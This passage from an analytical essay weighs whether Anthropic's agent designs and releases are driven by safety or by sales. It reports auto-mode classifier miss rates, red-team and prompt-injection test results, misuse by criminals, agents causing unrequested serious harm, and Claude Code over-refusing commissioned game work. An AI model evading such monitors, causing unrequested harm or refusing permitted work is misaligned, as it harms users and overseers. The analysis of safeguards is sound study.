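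Testimony is an exception, and it makes up a good deal of what AI companies tell the public. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes it from argument. We can check an argument for ourselves, so the character of the person who gives it doesn't matter. With testimony we rely on the speaker, so a liar's testimony deserves little credit. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on the website GreaterWrong, makes a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue. We can't examine all the positions it searched, so we trust its move because of what we know about how the program chooses moves.

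Klement adds a related case. Suppose somebody defends Anthropic by saying that its researchers understand AI better than almost anyone, and that they wouldn't all believe in building agents unless it were a good idea. The defender infers that the belief is true because its truth would best explain why the researchers hold it. A critic may fairly offer another explanation, such as their salaries and shares. This doesn't prove the researchers wrong, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

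Outsiders mostly have to take a company's word for its assessment of its own risks. When a developer publishes its agent's score on a safety test, they usually can't tell under what conditions the developer ran the test, or whether it left out an embarrassing result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list both among the things that public information rarely reveals, and think outsiders are right to be skeptical of companies "checking their own homework". *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which draws on interviews about detecting AI systems that have escaped control, recommends reading a company's safety disclosures like any other interested party's account of itself. Even an accurate disclosure may be a way to stand out from competitors, and the company still decides what to include.

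The more outsiders can check, the less they need to know about a company's motives. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report using material the public couldn't see. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want independent assessors to have the kind of access employees have and to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The chief executives of leading AI companies have recently committed to hosting such assessors. But Brundage and colleagues, who describe four levels of audit, say that auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest, which isn't yet feasible.

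Companies often mix arguments that readers can evaluate with claims that readers have to take on trust. According to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report covers the benefits of operating as a leading AI company as well as the risks. Readers can evaluate Anthropic's reasons for thinking that a careful company at the frontier does some good. But if Anthropic uses evidence that only it can see to estimate how much good it has done, readers have to take its word for the estimate.

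The norm-setting argument combines two claims, that Anthropic's rivals sell agents and that Anthropic chooses safer practices than those rivals do. Anyone can check the first, but outsiders never see many of the decisions that would show whether the second is true.

### How people come to believe what suits them

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed several decades of psychological research on how people's wishes affect their conclusions. Kunda argues that people who want a particular conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if the case seems good enough. Their wishes bias which memories, beliefs and rules of evidence come to mind. They feel objective because they don't notice that they are using only some of what they know.

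In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risks as serious. Men showed no such difference. In a later experiment, people who had reason to dislike a study's conclusion rated its methods as less sound than other readers did, though they could still tell the study's stronger points from its weaker ones.

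People also need some information from which to construct a reason for believing what they want to believe. Several experiments found that people who expected to interact with someone liked that person better than they otherwise would have. Another experiment found no such effect when participants knew only a few dull facts about the person, such as their taste in food and colors. Kunda suggests that these participants wanted to like the person but couldn't construct a reason to.

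There is a lot of evidence about whether a careful company's products make an industry safer, but much of it is ambiguous, so an intelligent person deciding whether a company should sell agents could build a respectable case for either answer. The plausibility of the norm-setting argument therefore doesn't help show whether it is a rationalization. Good arguments are plausible, but so are the rationalizations that people share, because they discard the implausible ones first.

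If people need a plausible case for selling a product, even those with a strong financial motive will stop selling it when the facts are bad enough. Suppose an agent deleted the files of one customer in ten. Nobody could make a case for selling it, so a company that withdrew it would reveal very little about its priorities. We learn more from decisions where the evidence about safety is unclear, because a desire for revenue can influence those without anyone having to believe something absurd.

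Kunda acknowledges that the evidence for this account was mostly indirect, and that some of the experiments might reflect what people already believed rather than what they wanted. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews three questions that are still open. The experiments also tested individuals. In a company, colleagues can point out one another's mistakes, although this helps less if they all own shares.

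### Why most product decisions tell us little

A company's decision helps distinguish a safety motive from a commercial one only if the decision is more likely under one motive than the other. For example, an agent that books travel might ask the customer before it spends more than $500. A company would include that step whether it wanted to keep people in control of agents or only wanted to avoid paying refunds.

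Investors expect the two motives to overlap a good deal. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a survey of 56 people in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, because they avoid expensive incidents and earn customers' trust. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good, so the survey is better evidence of investors' beliefs than of how these practices affect companies' financial results.

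Yet *Closing the AI Trust Gap* also argues that the market rewards speed and engagement more than trustworthiness, and that investment in responsible practices often brings no corresponding return. Both claims could be true, because the first few safeguards may pay for themselves by preventing disasters, while later ones cost more than they bring in. If a company adopts only the safeguards that pay for themselves, we can't tell whether safety or profit motivates it.

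Critics face the same difficulty with decisions that look greedy, such as a quick release, which the early-learning argument would also recommend.

Five tests can identify more informative evidence. They apply whether critics suspect Anthropic of dishonesty, self-deception or giving in to competition, because they concern what a company does and when it makes commitments, rather than what anyone there privately believes.

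### Does safety win when it conflicts with revenue?

Suppose an agent answers a company's email and shows each message to an employee before sending it. The developer tries removing that step and finds that 10% more customers renew their subscriptions, but that the agent sends three times as many messages to the wrong person. Keeping the step would be safer and removing it would bring in more revenue, so the developer's choice is evidence of which it puts first.

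Safety and commercial interests may only appear to conflict. If one misdirected message could lose the developer its largest customer, a purely commercial company would also keep a step requiring approval before an agent sends messages. Outsiders rarely know enough about a business to be sure that a cautious decision cost it money, especially over several years. Evidence of a conflict is most convincing when the company's own forecasts, made before the decision, show that it expected to lose money by being careful.

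The test can also be unfair to a company that chooses the revenue, because the company may sincerely believe the funding argument and plan to spend the extra 10% on research that will prevent much worse accidents. We should want to see the research before accepting this defense. The defense fails if the company's safety spending doesn't rise with its sales.

Outsiders may also hear mostly about the cases in which a developer chose safety. A developer that keeps the approval step will probably mention it in a blog post, while one that removes it may describe the product only as faster. If a developer faces ten such conflicts and chooses safety in three, the public may hear only about those three. A list of commercial sacrifices is therefore more informative when someone outside the company compiles it.

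### Was the act too expensive to fake?

The economist Michael Spence explained how a burdensome act can reveal something that words can't. In Spence (1973), *Job Market Signaling*, employers can't tell how productive applicants are, but they can see how much education each one has. The simplest version has two groups of workers, the less productive worth 1 to an employer and the more productive worth 2. The total burden of a given amount of education, in money, time and effort, is twice as great for the less productive workers.

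Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everybody else, and that enough education costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive one 0.75. The less productive worker would get 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, so he doesn't study. The more productive worker gets 1.25 by studying, which is more than 1, so she does. Employers can then tell them apart, even if the education taught her nothing useful.

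But if the required education cost the two groups only 0.5 and 0.25, both would get it, and employers would learn nothing from it. Even an expensive signal distinguishes two groups only if it costs the better group less and the costs are in the right range.

Imagine a company that has built an agent for browsing the web. It could delay the launch by three months to make the agent more resistant to prompt injection, but it would lose $30 million in sales. Suppose a company that cares about safety would pay $15 million to prevent the attacks, and a company that cares only about money would pay nothing. Customers who admire the delay will later spend more on the company's products. The table shows which companies would delay.

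| Extra sales from a careful reputation | Commercial company's net result | Safety-focused company's net result | Who delays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Loses $20 million | Loses $5 million | Neither |
| $20 million | Loses $10 million | Gains $5 million | Only the safety-focused company |
| $40 million | Gains $10 million | Gains $25 million | Both |

The safety-focused company's result includes $15 million, the value it places on preventing the attacks. The figures are invented, but they show how we could misjudge a company's motives by looking at whether it delays. If a reputation for care is valuable enough, a greedy company delays too. If that reputation is worth very little, a company that cares moderately about safety launches on time, and we would be wrong to conclude that it doesn't care at all.

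Spence acknowledged that any other benefits of education, such as social status, have to be added to the wage. His signaling model also leaves out people who signal often enough to invest in a reputation. Most job applicants don't, but an AI company releases products every few months to the same customers, journalists and regulators, so a sacrifice now can be an investment in its future credibility.

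Companies can make an act expensive in several ways. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, applied four of them to AI in a 2023 report. The company with the browsing agent could pay for security testing before the launch (a sunk cost), commit to paying outside inspectors every year (an installment cost), or make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break (tying its hands). It could also take on a reducible cost, which it pays at the start but can recover through its later conduct. For example, it might deposit $20 million with an independent body and get the money back if it passes two years of inspections.

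*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) tested these mechanisms in experiments on international relations. All four could make a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. If that carries over to companies, an ordinary public promise with little at stake shouldn't persuade anyone, but even a modest deposit might.

A sacrifice that only a sincere actor would make today may later be worth making for an insincere one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It describes a "power shift" problem, in which a sacrifice that looks large now is small compared with what the country could gain later, so an aggressive country could behave well until it had the advantage and then stop. It also describes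 a "type shift" problem, in which the country was sincere but its leaders change, or power changes them.

Both problems have counterparts in business. If a company gave up $50 million when its sales were $500 million a year, we can infer less from that about what it will do when one product brings in $50 billion. The founders who made the sacrifice may also have left since then, or taken on shareholders who wouldn't make it again.

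### Did the reason come before the incentive?

Suppose a company that sells only a chatbot publishes a statement that no agent should spend money without a person's approval. Six months later, it launches a shopping agent that asks before each purchase. The company can't have invented the rule to excuse the product. If it had published the rule a month after the launch, it might have designed the agent for other reasons and then called the design a principle.

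Psychologists have found that timing also affects how individuals reason. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda discusses, people who expected to have to justify their judgments to others reasoned more carefully and made fewer errors, but only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. Finding out afterward had no effect, presumably because they had already interpreted the evidence in their usual way. An executive who doesn't have to defend a product publicly until after a successful launch may be in a similar position.

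An early reason can still mislead if it is too general. A rule about approving purchases restricts what the shopping agent can do, and outsiders can see whether the company follows it, while a statement that AI should benefit humanity restricts hardly anything. A company that publishes a dozen broad principles each year will also have one that suits whatever it decides to sell next, so we should look at the principles it stopped mentioning as well as the one it quotes.

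The test can be too harsh on reasons given late. For example, the company might discover that sellers hide instructions in product descriptions, and only then forbid the shopping agent to follow them. A late reason is more believable when the company can point to the new fact that prompted it.

### Did the company say what would make it stop?

A company might release an agent that pays invoices and announce beforehand that it will switch the agent off if more than one payment in 10,000 goes to the wrong account. If the agent makes 500,000 payments a week, that allows up to 50 such mistakes a week. Anyone who believes the company is releasing the agent to learn about safety can then see which result would change the company's decision.

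Without such a limit, people tend to adjust their standards to the result. Kunda describes a study in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two pieces of research, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Each side was more critical of the methods behind the finding it disliked, and raised respectable objections, such as that the sample was too small. Similarly, if the invoice agent misdirected 80 payments in a week, its developers could probably think of sensible reasons why that week was unusual. Choosing the limit beforehand would make it harder for them to take those reasons too seriously.

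The company could easily choose a limit it will never reach. If its own tests found one mistake in a million payments, then a limit of one in 10,000 allows a hundred times as many mistakes as it expects, and the promise barely constrains it. And if only the company counts the mistakes, the public again has to rely on its testimony.

A company can also change the limit. Doing this when the agent is about to exceed it looks bad, and often is, but the original number may have been a poor guess. For example, half of the "mistakes" might have been payments to suppliers that had changed banks. The company can make its revisions more credible by saying at the start what kind of evidence would justify one and letting someone else decide whether it has that evidence.

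The absence of a stopping condition weakens a claim that a company released a product mainly to study its safety. But we shouldn't conclude too much from it, because the company's lawyers may advise against such a precise promise when customers could sue if the company broke it.

### Does the company judge its rivals in the same way?

Suppose a company releases an agent that can control a customer's home computer and says early release is the best way to find problems. Two months later, a competitor releases a similar agent with similar safeguards, and the company calls that release reckless. The argument for early release applies equally to both products, so if the company accepts it only for its own, something else must be affecting its judgment.

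Researchers have tried the same idea on individuals, with some success. Kunda reports that in a follow-up to the capital punishment study, telling people to be objective did not reduce their bias. But the bias disappeared when the researchers asked them how they would have judged the same study if it had reached the opposite result. A company could ask its staff what they would think of a planned release if a competitor had announced it, and write down the answer before deciding.

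The norm-setting argument is especially vulnerable to this test because it permits only safety-focused companies to build agents. Suppose each of five developers believes it is more careful than the other four. At most one of them can be right, but all five will conclude that they should build agents, so the argument would not stop any of them.

A developer can easily come to believe that it is more safety-focused than its rivals. Kunda reports that people are more likely to consider themselves above average on vague traits, which each person can define in a flattering way, than on precise ones. The tendency shrinks when researchers give everyone the same specific definition. "Safety-focused" is vague because one developer might take it to mean doing the most research, another having the fewest accidents, and a third worrying the most. To use the norm-setting argument honestly, a company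 would have to define the term and accept that any rival who fits the definition has the same permission.

But different treatment isn't always a double standard, since the competitor's agent might have access to the customer's bank account when the company's own agent doesn't. Equal treatment doesn't prove good faith either, because a company that wants no restrictions on its own products has a reason to be lenient about everyone else's. Several careless companies could therefore all pass this test by approving of one another's products.

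### A worked example

Probability can combine evidence of different strengths. The question in this example is whether safety or revenue would prevail if they conflicted at some AI company. The figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

One can start at even odds (1 to 1), a 50% probability that safety would prevail. For each new piece of evidence, one then multiplies the odds by how likely that evidence was if safety prevails, divided by how likely it was if commerce does.

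The company releases a popular agent. Nearly any company would do this if it could, so suppose the probability of a release is 0.8 if safety prevails and 0.95 if commerce does. The odds that safety prevails then fall from 1 to 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 46%. The release is weak evidence of greed, and a critic who treats it as proof is drawing much too strong a conclusion.

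Then the company finishes a powerful new model and decides to withhold it. If a company where safety prevails would do this with probability 0.5, and one where commerce prevails with probability 0.1, the decision raises the odds that safety prevails fivefold, to 4.2 to 1, or a probability of 81%.

But the company might also withhold a model to protect its reputation, to avoid legal trouble, or because it lacks the computing power to serve many customers at once. If these reasons raise the probability that a commercial company would withhold the model from 0.1 to 0.3, the decision multiplies the odds by only 1.67, to about 1.4 to 1, or a probability of 58%.

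| Chance that a commercial company would withhold the model | Odds multiplied by | Final odds for safety | Probability that safety prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 8.4 to 1 | 89% |
| 10% | 5 | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
| 30% | 1.67 | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.84 to 1 | 46% |

In every row, the company has withheld a model and released a popular one. Two people who agree about everything else could still reach final probabilities of 89% and 46% because they disagree about how often a commercial company would withhold a model. If that estimate is above about 42%, the evidence from the withheld model no longer offsets the evidence from the popular release, and the final probability is below 50%.

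The chance that a purely commercial company would withhold a model may not be tiny. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarizes an April TIME article reporting that leading AI companies increasingly restrict access to their most capable models because of dangers in areas such as hacking and biology. If companies with quite different attitudes to safety do this, a commercial company might well do it too. But restricting a model isn't the same as withholding it, since a company can still charge the few customers it admits. The other companies may also care about safety, in which case their caution doesn't show what a purely commercial company would do.

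The result also depends on the starting probability. If the chance in the table is 30%, the popular release and the withheld model together raise a 20% probability that safety would prevail to 26%, and an 80% probability to 85%. Two people who start that far apart can both reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree about as much as before.

Counting examples can't settle the matter, because a company's decisions aren't independent of one another. A critic could count ten popular releases, multiply the odds by 0.84 for each, and arrive at a probability of 15%. A defender could take the nine expensive decisions on Amodei's list, multiply by 1.67 for each, and arrive at odds of about 99 to 1. Both calculations are wrong. Once we know that a company sells agents, another popular agent is hardly surprising, and the desire for a reputation for caution could explain all nine expensive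 decisions.

We need details that make the alternative explanations more or less likely. If the company withheld its model a week after a regulator threatened to sue, the decision is very weak evidence of a safety motive, because a purely commercial company would probably have done the same. The evidence would be much stronger if no law applied, the company had computing power to spare, and it told nobody outside about the decision for a year, since it could hardly have been seeking publicity. Outsiders seldom have this information, but Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to staff and to records of how companies allocate computing power and make decisions.

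## Do the design and release of Anthropic's agents look driven by safety or by sales?

Anthropic's own safety teams objected to Claude Code before it was public. Cherny told The Pragmatic Engineer that around September 2024 these teams thought it was unsafe to let a model run commands on someone's computer. They saw no way to solve the problem, so they didn't think the company could launch the tool. To solve it, Cherny and Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, came up with permission prompts, which require the user's approval before the agent runs a command that might be unsafe.

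Claude Code's permission prompts are some of the best evidence that concern for safety affected its design. Anthropic added them before the product had customers, and they made the agent slower and more annoying to use. But a company that cared only about sales would have wanted them too, since few programmers would try an agent that might delete their work without asking. The prompts also didn't solve the problem that the safety teams had raised. Anthropic left it to users to handle and went ahead with the project. We don't know what Anthropic would have done if nobody had thought of such an easy answer.

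Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, explains that relying on users was workable because most were programmers, who could understand the commands they saw. But within weeks, people were approving requests without paying much attention.

Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so that rate isn't alarming in itself. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts a task. They evidently can supervise an agent when the question is worth their time, and Anthropic was asking them too many minor questions.

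### Fewer questions

Programmers who got tired of the permission prompts could switch them off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, calls this setting "unsafe in most situations", and the command to turn it on includes the word "dangerously". Anthropic offered it anyway, and by the summer a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

Safety and sales did conflict here. Anthropic could have removed the setting or allowed it only in an isolated environment, but it would have lost some customers, perhaps to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which has a similar setting. The choice is defensible, because a programmer working on a disposable machine risks little and the word "dangerously" warns users. Still, Anthropic chose convenience over caution even though it hopes to make caution the norm.

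Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a middle way. Its classifier skips file reading and edits to the current project, and checks riskier actions, such as running commands, in two stages. The first stage is quick and errs toward blocking. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage checks the blocked actions more thoroughly and allows some of them. With both stages, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

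Anthropic therefore let through more than twice as many dangerous actions in order to interrupt people less. If an agent took 200 harmless actions that needed checking, the first stage alone would wrongly stop about 17 of them, and both stages together would stop about one. Users who kept getting false alarms might well turn off every check, so the more convenient system could also be safer. This argument is reasonable, but a company could use it to justify loosening almost any safeguard. The 17% figure is also rough, because it comes from only 52 real cases.

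To its credit, Anthropic published that figure and called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action. It said auto mode was mainly for people who would otherwise skip the checks, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised using it in isolated environments. In August, five months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, including for careful users who had not chosen another setting.

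By then Anthropic had better evidence about how badly people review commands. It had paid 1,053 testers to do coding work without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, Anthropic changed the text of a permission request to show a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out how many commands were stopped by both, by only the tester, by only auto mode, or by neither.

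| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding the tester to auto mode would have caught only six more commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a programmer guarding an employer's customer database might do better. Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users may choose manual approval for riskier work, though. Together, the two studies are decent evidence that auto mode is safer than approval by a typical user, which proved an easy standard to meet, but they don't show that it is safer than approval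 by a careful user.

The commercial case for auto mode is just as good. Anthropic reports that business customers who use it finish about 25% more code changes, although that may be because the keenest programmers adopted it first. An agent that rarely stops can also work for hours, which makes Anthropic's more expensive models more useful.

The desire to charge for more usage explains the change less well. Anthropic began with flat-rate plans, where an extra hour of work uses Anthropic's computing power without directly adding to the customer's bill. It also stopped charging those customers for the classifier. Some of them will reach their usage limits and buy a bigger plan, but the simpler explanation is that Anthropic wanted a better product.

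By August there were both safety and sales reasons to favor auto mode, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more. Anthropic does at least take the same risk itself, since auto mode is the default for its own staff. It reports that the classifier once stopped Claude from shutting down hundreds of processors that were training models.

### Did rivals copy the safeguards?

About a month after Anthropic launched auto mode, OpenAI released a similar safeguard for Codex, in which a second agent approves or refuses risky actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* without mentioning Anthropic. The only signs that OpenAI copied Anthropic are the timing and the resemblance, and both are weak. OpenAI's users were also tired of approving commands, so its engineers could easily have had the same idea, and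 a month isn't long to build and test such a system from scratch.

There is no good public evidence from 2026 that a rival copied any specific safeguard from Claude Code. If OpenAI did copy this one, that would be an easy test of the norm-setting argument, because rivals already have a reason to copy a safeguard that makes the agent more pleasant to use.

Anthropic has used auto mode to compete on safety. It hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with Codex's equivalent safeguard, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

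The result is better evidence that Anthropic's models resist these attempts than that auto mode blocks them, because almost none succeeded against the models even with the safeguards off. The average success rate was 0.09% for the Claude models, compared with 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic commissioned the test, which also left out the protections each company builds into its own browser tools. OpenAI had updated its safeguard by the time Anthropic published the result. But customers have had few such comparisons. If they begin to use them to choose agents, OpenAI will have a commercial reason to catch up, which is how a race to the top is supposed to work.

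### A sandbox that rivals can use

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, whatever the agent tries to do. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can change files only inside the project folder, and they can't use the network unless the user allows it. Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because most commands inside it no longer needed approval.

Anthropic open-sourced the sandbox's code so that outsiders could inspect the boundary and other developers could use the code. It writes in its documentation that this helps the wider community "build safer, more secure" agents (Anthropic). On Lenny's Podcast, Cherny said that the sandbox works with any company's agent and offered it as an example of the race to the top (Versolexis).

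Few of Anthropic's product decisions fit the norm-setting argument as well as the open-source release of its sandbox, which gave competitors a working safeguard and asked for nothing in return. But Anthropic gave up little, because the sandbox relies on isolation tools that already existed for macOS and Linux, and outside programmers who inspect the code may find its faults for free. The release also earns goodwill. Willison (2026) called Anthropic's description of its sandboxes "fantastic" and thought it was time to take another look at the open-source version.

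Anthropic gave up little by giving away the sandbox, so the release is weak evidence of a generous motive. But a company that wanted to spread a practice would also make it easy to adopt. We would learn more from whether OpenAI or Google used the sandbox, or whether independent developers used it for agents they would otherwise have left unprotected.

Anthropic's own use of the sandbox is less impressive, because in Claude Code it "is off by default", according to its documentation (Anthropic). Yet Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that protections that depend on a model's judgment will never be completely effective and so "can't stand alone". Someone who installs Claude Code on an ordinary plan and changes no settings now gets auto mode, which depends on a model's judgment, and no sandbox.

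Anthropic probably leaves sandboxing off by default for convenience. It describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure it for each new task. A company focused on safety might make the same choice, since a sandbox doesn't protect people who get annoyed and turn it off. But if Anthropic wants to establish norms, its defaults matter more than its optional settings, because most people never change the defaults.

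Anthropic was stricter with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Most office workers can't judge whether a command is dangerous, so Anthropic didn't rely on them for that. It ran the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, where the agent could access only the folder the user had selected and a folder of Claude's own settings. In the original design, no part of the system could grant an exception.

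Relying on the virtual machine also caused problems for customers. If it failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic later moved the part of the agent that talks to the user outside the machine, but kept the code that the agent executes inside it, and says this made little difference to security. Large customers also complained that their security software couldn't monitor what the agent did inside the machine. Anthropic kept the isolation and gave administrators records they could collect afterward, which it admits isn't the same as live monitoring.

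This is a modest example of Anthropic keeping a safeguard that some valuable customers disliked. Safety and sales only partly conflicted here, because those customers had security reasons for their complaint, and isolation also protects Anthropic from bad publicity if an agent deletes somebody's family photographs. Still, a company in a hurry to please big buyers could have agreed to drop the safeguard.

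### Ten days to an office agent

Anthropic was in a hurry to release Cowork. Cherny said on Lenny's Podcast that a small team built it in 10 days, using Claude Code to write the code, and that "we launched it early, even though it was rough".

The ten days are less alarming than they sound, because the team had already spent a couple of months trying out ideas for such a product, and Cowork runs on the same underlying agent as Claude Code, which had been in public use for almost a year. Cherny told The Pragmatic Engineer that much of the new work was on safety, including the virtual machine and protections against accidental deletion. The shortcoming he described at launch was that Cowork ran only on Macs.

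But Claude Code had about three months of wide use inside Anthropic before its preview, among people who could read its commands. Cowork was for people who couldn't, and Cherny's account makes a trial that long unlikely. An outsider later found a way to get files out of Cowork despite its isolation, and Anthropic fixed the fault. Outsiders also reported faults in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026, including three where the protections took effect too late. More testing might not have found any of these, since all complicated software has faults. But when a company launches early, its customers use the product while people are still looking for faults.

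Cowork's design shows considerable concern for safety, but its schedule looks more like that of a company trying to stay ahead. The rush wasn't unusual. Cherny said speed was early on the team's "only advantage" while explaining one of the team's working principles, that people should do today anything they can do today. The first version of Claude Code's plugins, which let users add features to the agent, was mostly the work of a few hundred AI agents that one engineer left running over a weekend. A person does review every change before Anthropic releases it.

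The team spent months on "agent teams", a feature that lets several copies of Claude work together, and probably built hundreds of versions of it. Cherny said they did this because the feature had to feel right to use. Apart from the internal trial of Claude Code itself, he gave no example of the team holding back a finished feature for that long because it might be unsafe.

### What is a research preview for?

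Anthropic launched Claude Code, Cowork, agent teams and auto mode as "research previews". On Lenny's Podcast, Cherny said Cowork had the label because Anthropic still had to make sure it was safe in the real world. But he told The Pragmatic Engineer that agent teams had the label because they use so much computing power that not everyone would want them. He also said of Anthropic's products in general that "we always launch a little bit before it's ready".

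So the label sometimes refers to safety research and sometimes to an unfinished product. Both uses help a business, because customers forgive more faults in a preview. To tell whether a preview was for safety research, we should ask what Anthropic studied and whether the findings could have changed its plans.

Auto mode does fairly well by that standard. Between the preview and the decision to make it the default, Anthropic ran the experiment with paid testers, analyzed real sessions, and had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier. After Anthropic made improvements in response, the classifier missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic then published the results, including unflattering ones. Anthropic would have done better still to announce in March how safe auto mode had to be before becoming the default. It gave business customers on its Enterprise plan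 more time to review the change than individuals, which was considerate, but these are also the customers it has the most to lose by upsetting.

Cherny did not name a specific question that the Cowork preview was meant to answer, or a result that would have led Anthropic to withdraw it.

### Misuse, and the case for more access

Anthropic has learned from real use about dangers other than careless approvals. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and threaten to publish it. That November it described a spying campaign that it attributed to the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code for most of the work and broke into a few of their roughly 30 targets. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, shared information with the authorities and improved its systems for detecting such attacks.

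These cases support the early-learning argument, but they are weaker evidence about Anthropic's priorities. Banning a few criminals loses Anthropic very little revenue, and any large software company would want them gone. Publishing the details was more awkward for Anthropic, although a story about an agent that can do a spy's work also advertises the agent's abilities.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, applies to Claude Code by name and includes guidelines for agents. It allows the company to slow down, suspend or end a customer's access for a suspected violation. This monitoring puts some revenue at risk. But Anthropic kept selling Claude Code to the public, and a safeguard that drove away many honest customers would be much stronger evidence that it puts safety first.

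One restriction did annoy honest customers. In the autumn of 2026, Claude Code began refusing to recreate existing games, and developers complained that it was also refusing work their clients had commissioned (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*). Within days Anthropic loosened the rule, and Claude began offering to build an original game of the same type instead (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*). The rule appears to have been about copying other people's work rather than safety, so it shows only that Anthropic will sometimes turn business away.

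Over the longer term, Anthropic has given its agents more freedom. It wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused "out of hand" to give Claude enough access to bring down one of the company's internal services. Such access is now routine there. Anthropic says that better safeguards have made accidents less likely, and that agents now do so much useful work that not deploying them would mean giving up a lot. It concedes that the damage an agent could do keeps growing.

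This is nearly the reverse of what Anthropic said in October 2024, when it thought it better to give Claude new powers while the model was still weak. Now it treats the model's strength as a reason to give it more access. Both arguments can be right, because the safeguards have improved. But together they justify release whether a model is weak or strong, so a company that accepts both needs some other way to decide when not to release one. Anthropic has decided against general release at least once, in April 2026, when it judged a model too dangerous.

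### Outside agents and the subscription ban

On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans to run agents made by other developers, starting with OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that can run continuously, browsing the web, answering messages and managing a calendar. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025, and it can run on Claude or a competitor's model. People could still run it on Claude, but they had to pay for what they used.

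Cherny gave limited capacity as Anthropic's reason, saying that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that the company was prioritizing customers who used its own products and its paid programming interface. This is believable. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that one copy of OpenClaw running for a day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of Claude at Anthropic's usual prices, while the most expensive plan it mentions cost $200 a month. Anthropic's own costs were presumably lower than its prices, but it must have been losing money on the heaviest users.

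Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product and then shutting out open source. He had joined OpenAI in February, seven weeks before the ban, so some people suspected that Anthropic was punishing a competitor. He and an investor, Dave Morin, tried to negotiate, but by their account they got only a week's delay. Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee and offered discounts on extra usage. Some users still expected to pay 10 to 50 times as much as before.

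A shortage of computing power explains why Anthropic had to limit something, but not why the new rule depended on who had made the agent. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* notes that Anthropic had already tightened usage limits at busy times for its own customers. It could have set the same limit for everybody and let subscribers use it on any agent they liked, but it exempted Claude Code. Outside agents may have used far more computing per subscriber, which would justify some difference in treatment, but deciding which customers get a scarce resource is still a commercial decision.

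Anthropic's next move also looks commercial. In May it announced that outside agents could return, with a separate monthly credit. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* called this "a major reversal". The new limit would also have covered some automated uses of Anthropic's own tools, so it fit the capacity explanation better than the April ban had. Customers still disliked it, and some said they were moving to Codex, which OpenAI was offering to new business customers free for two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*.

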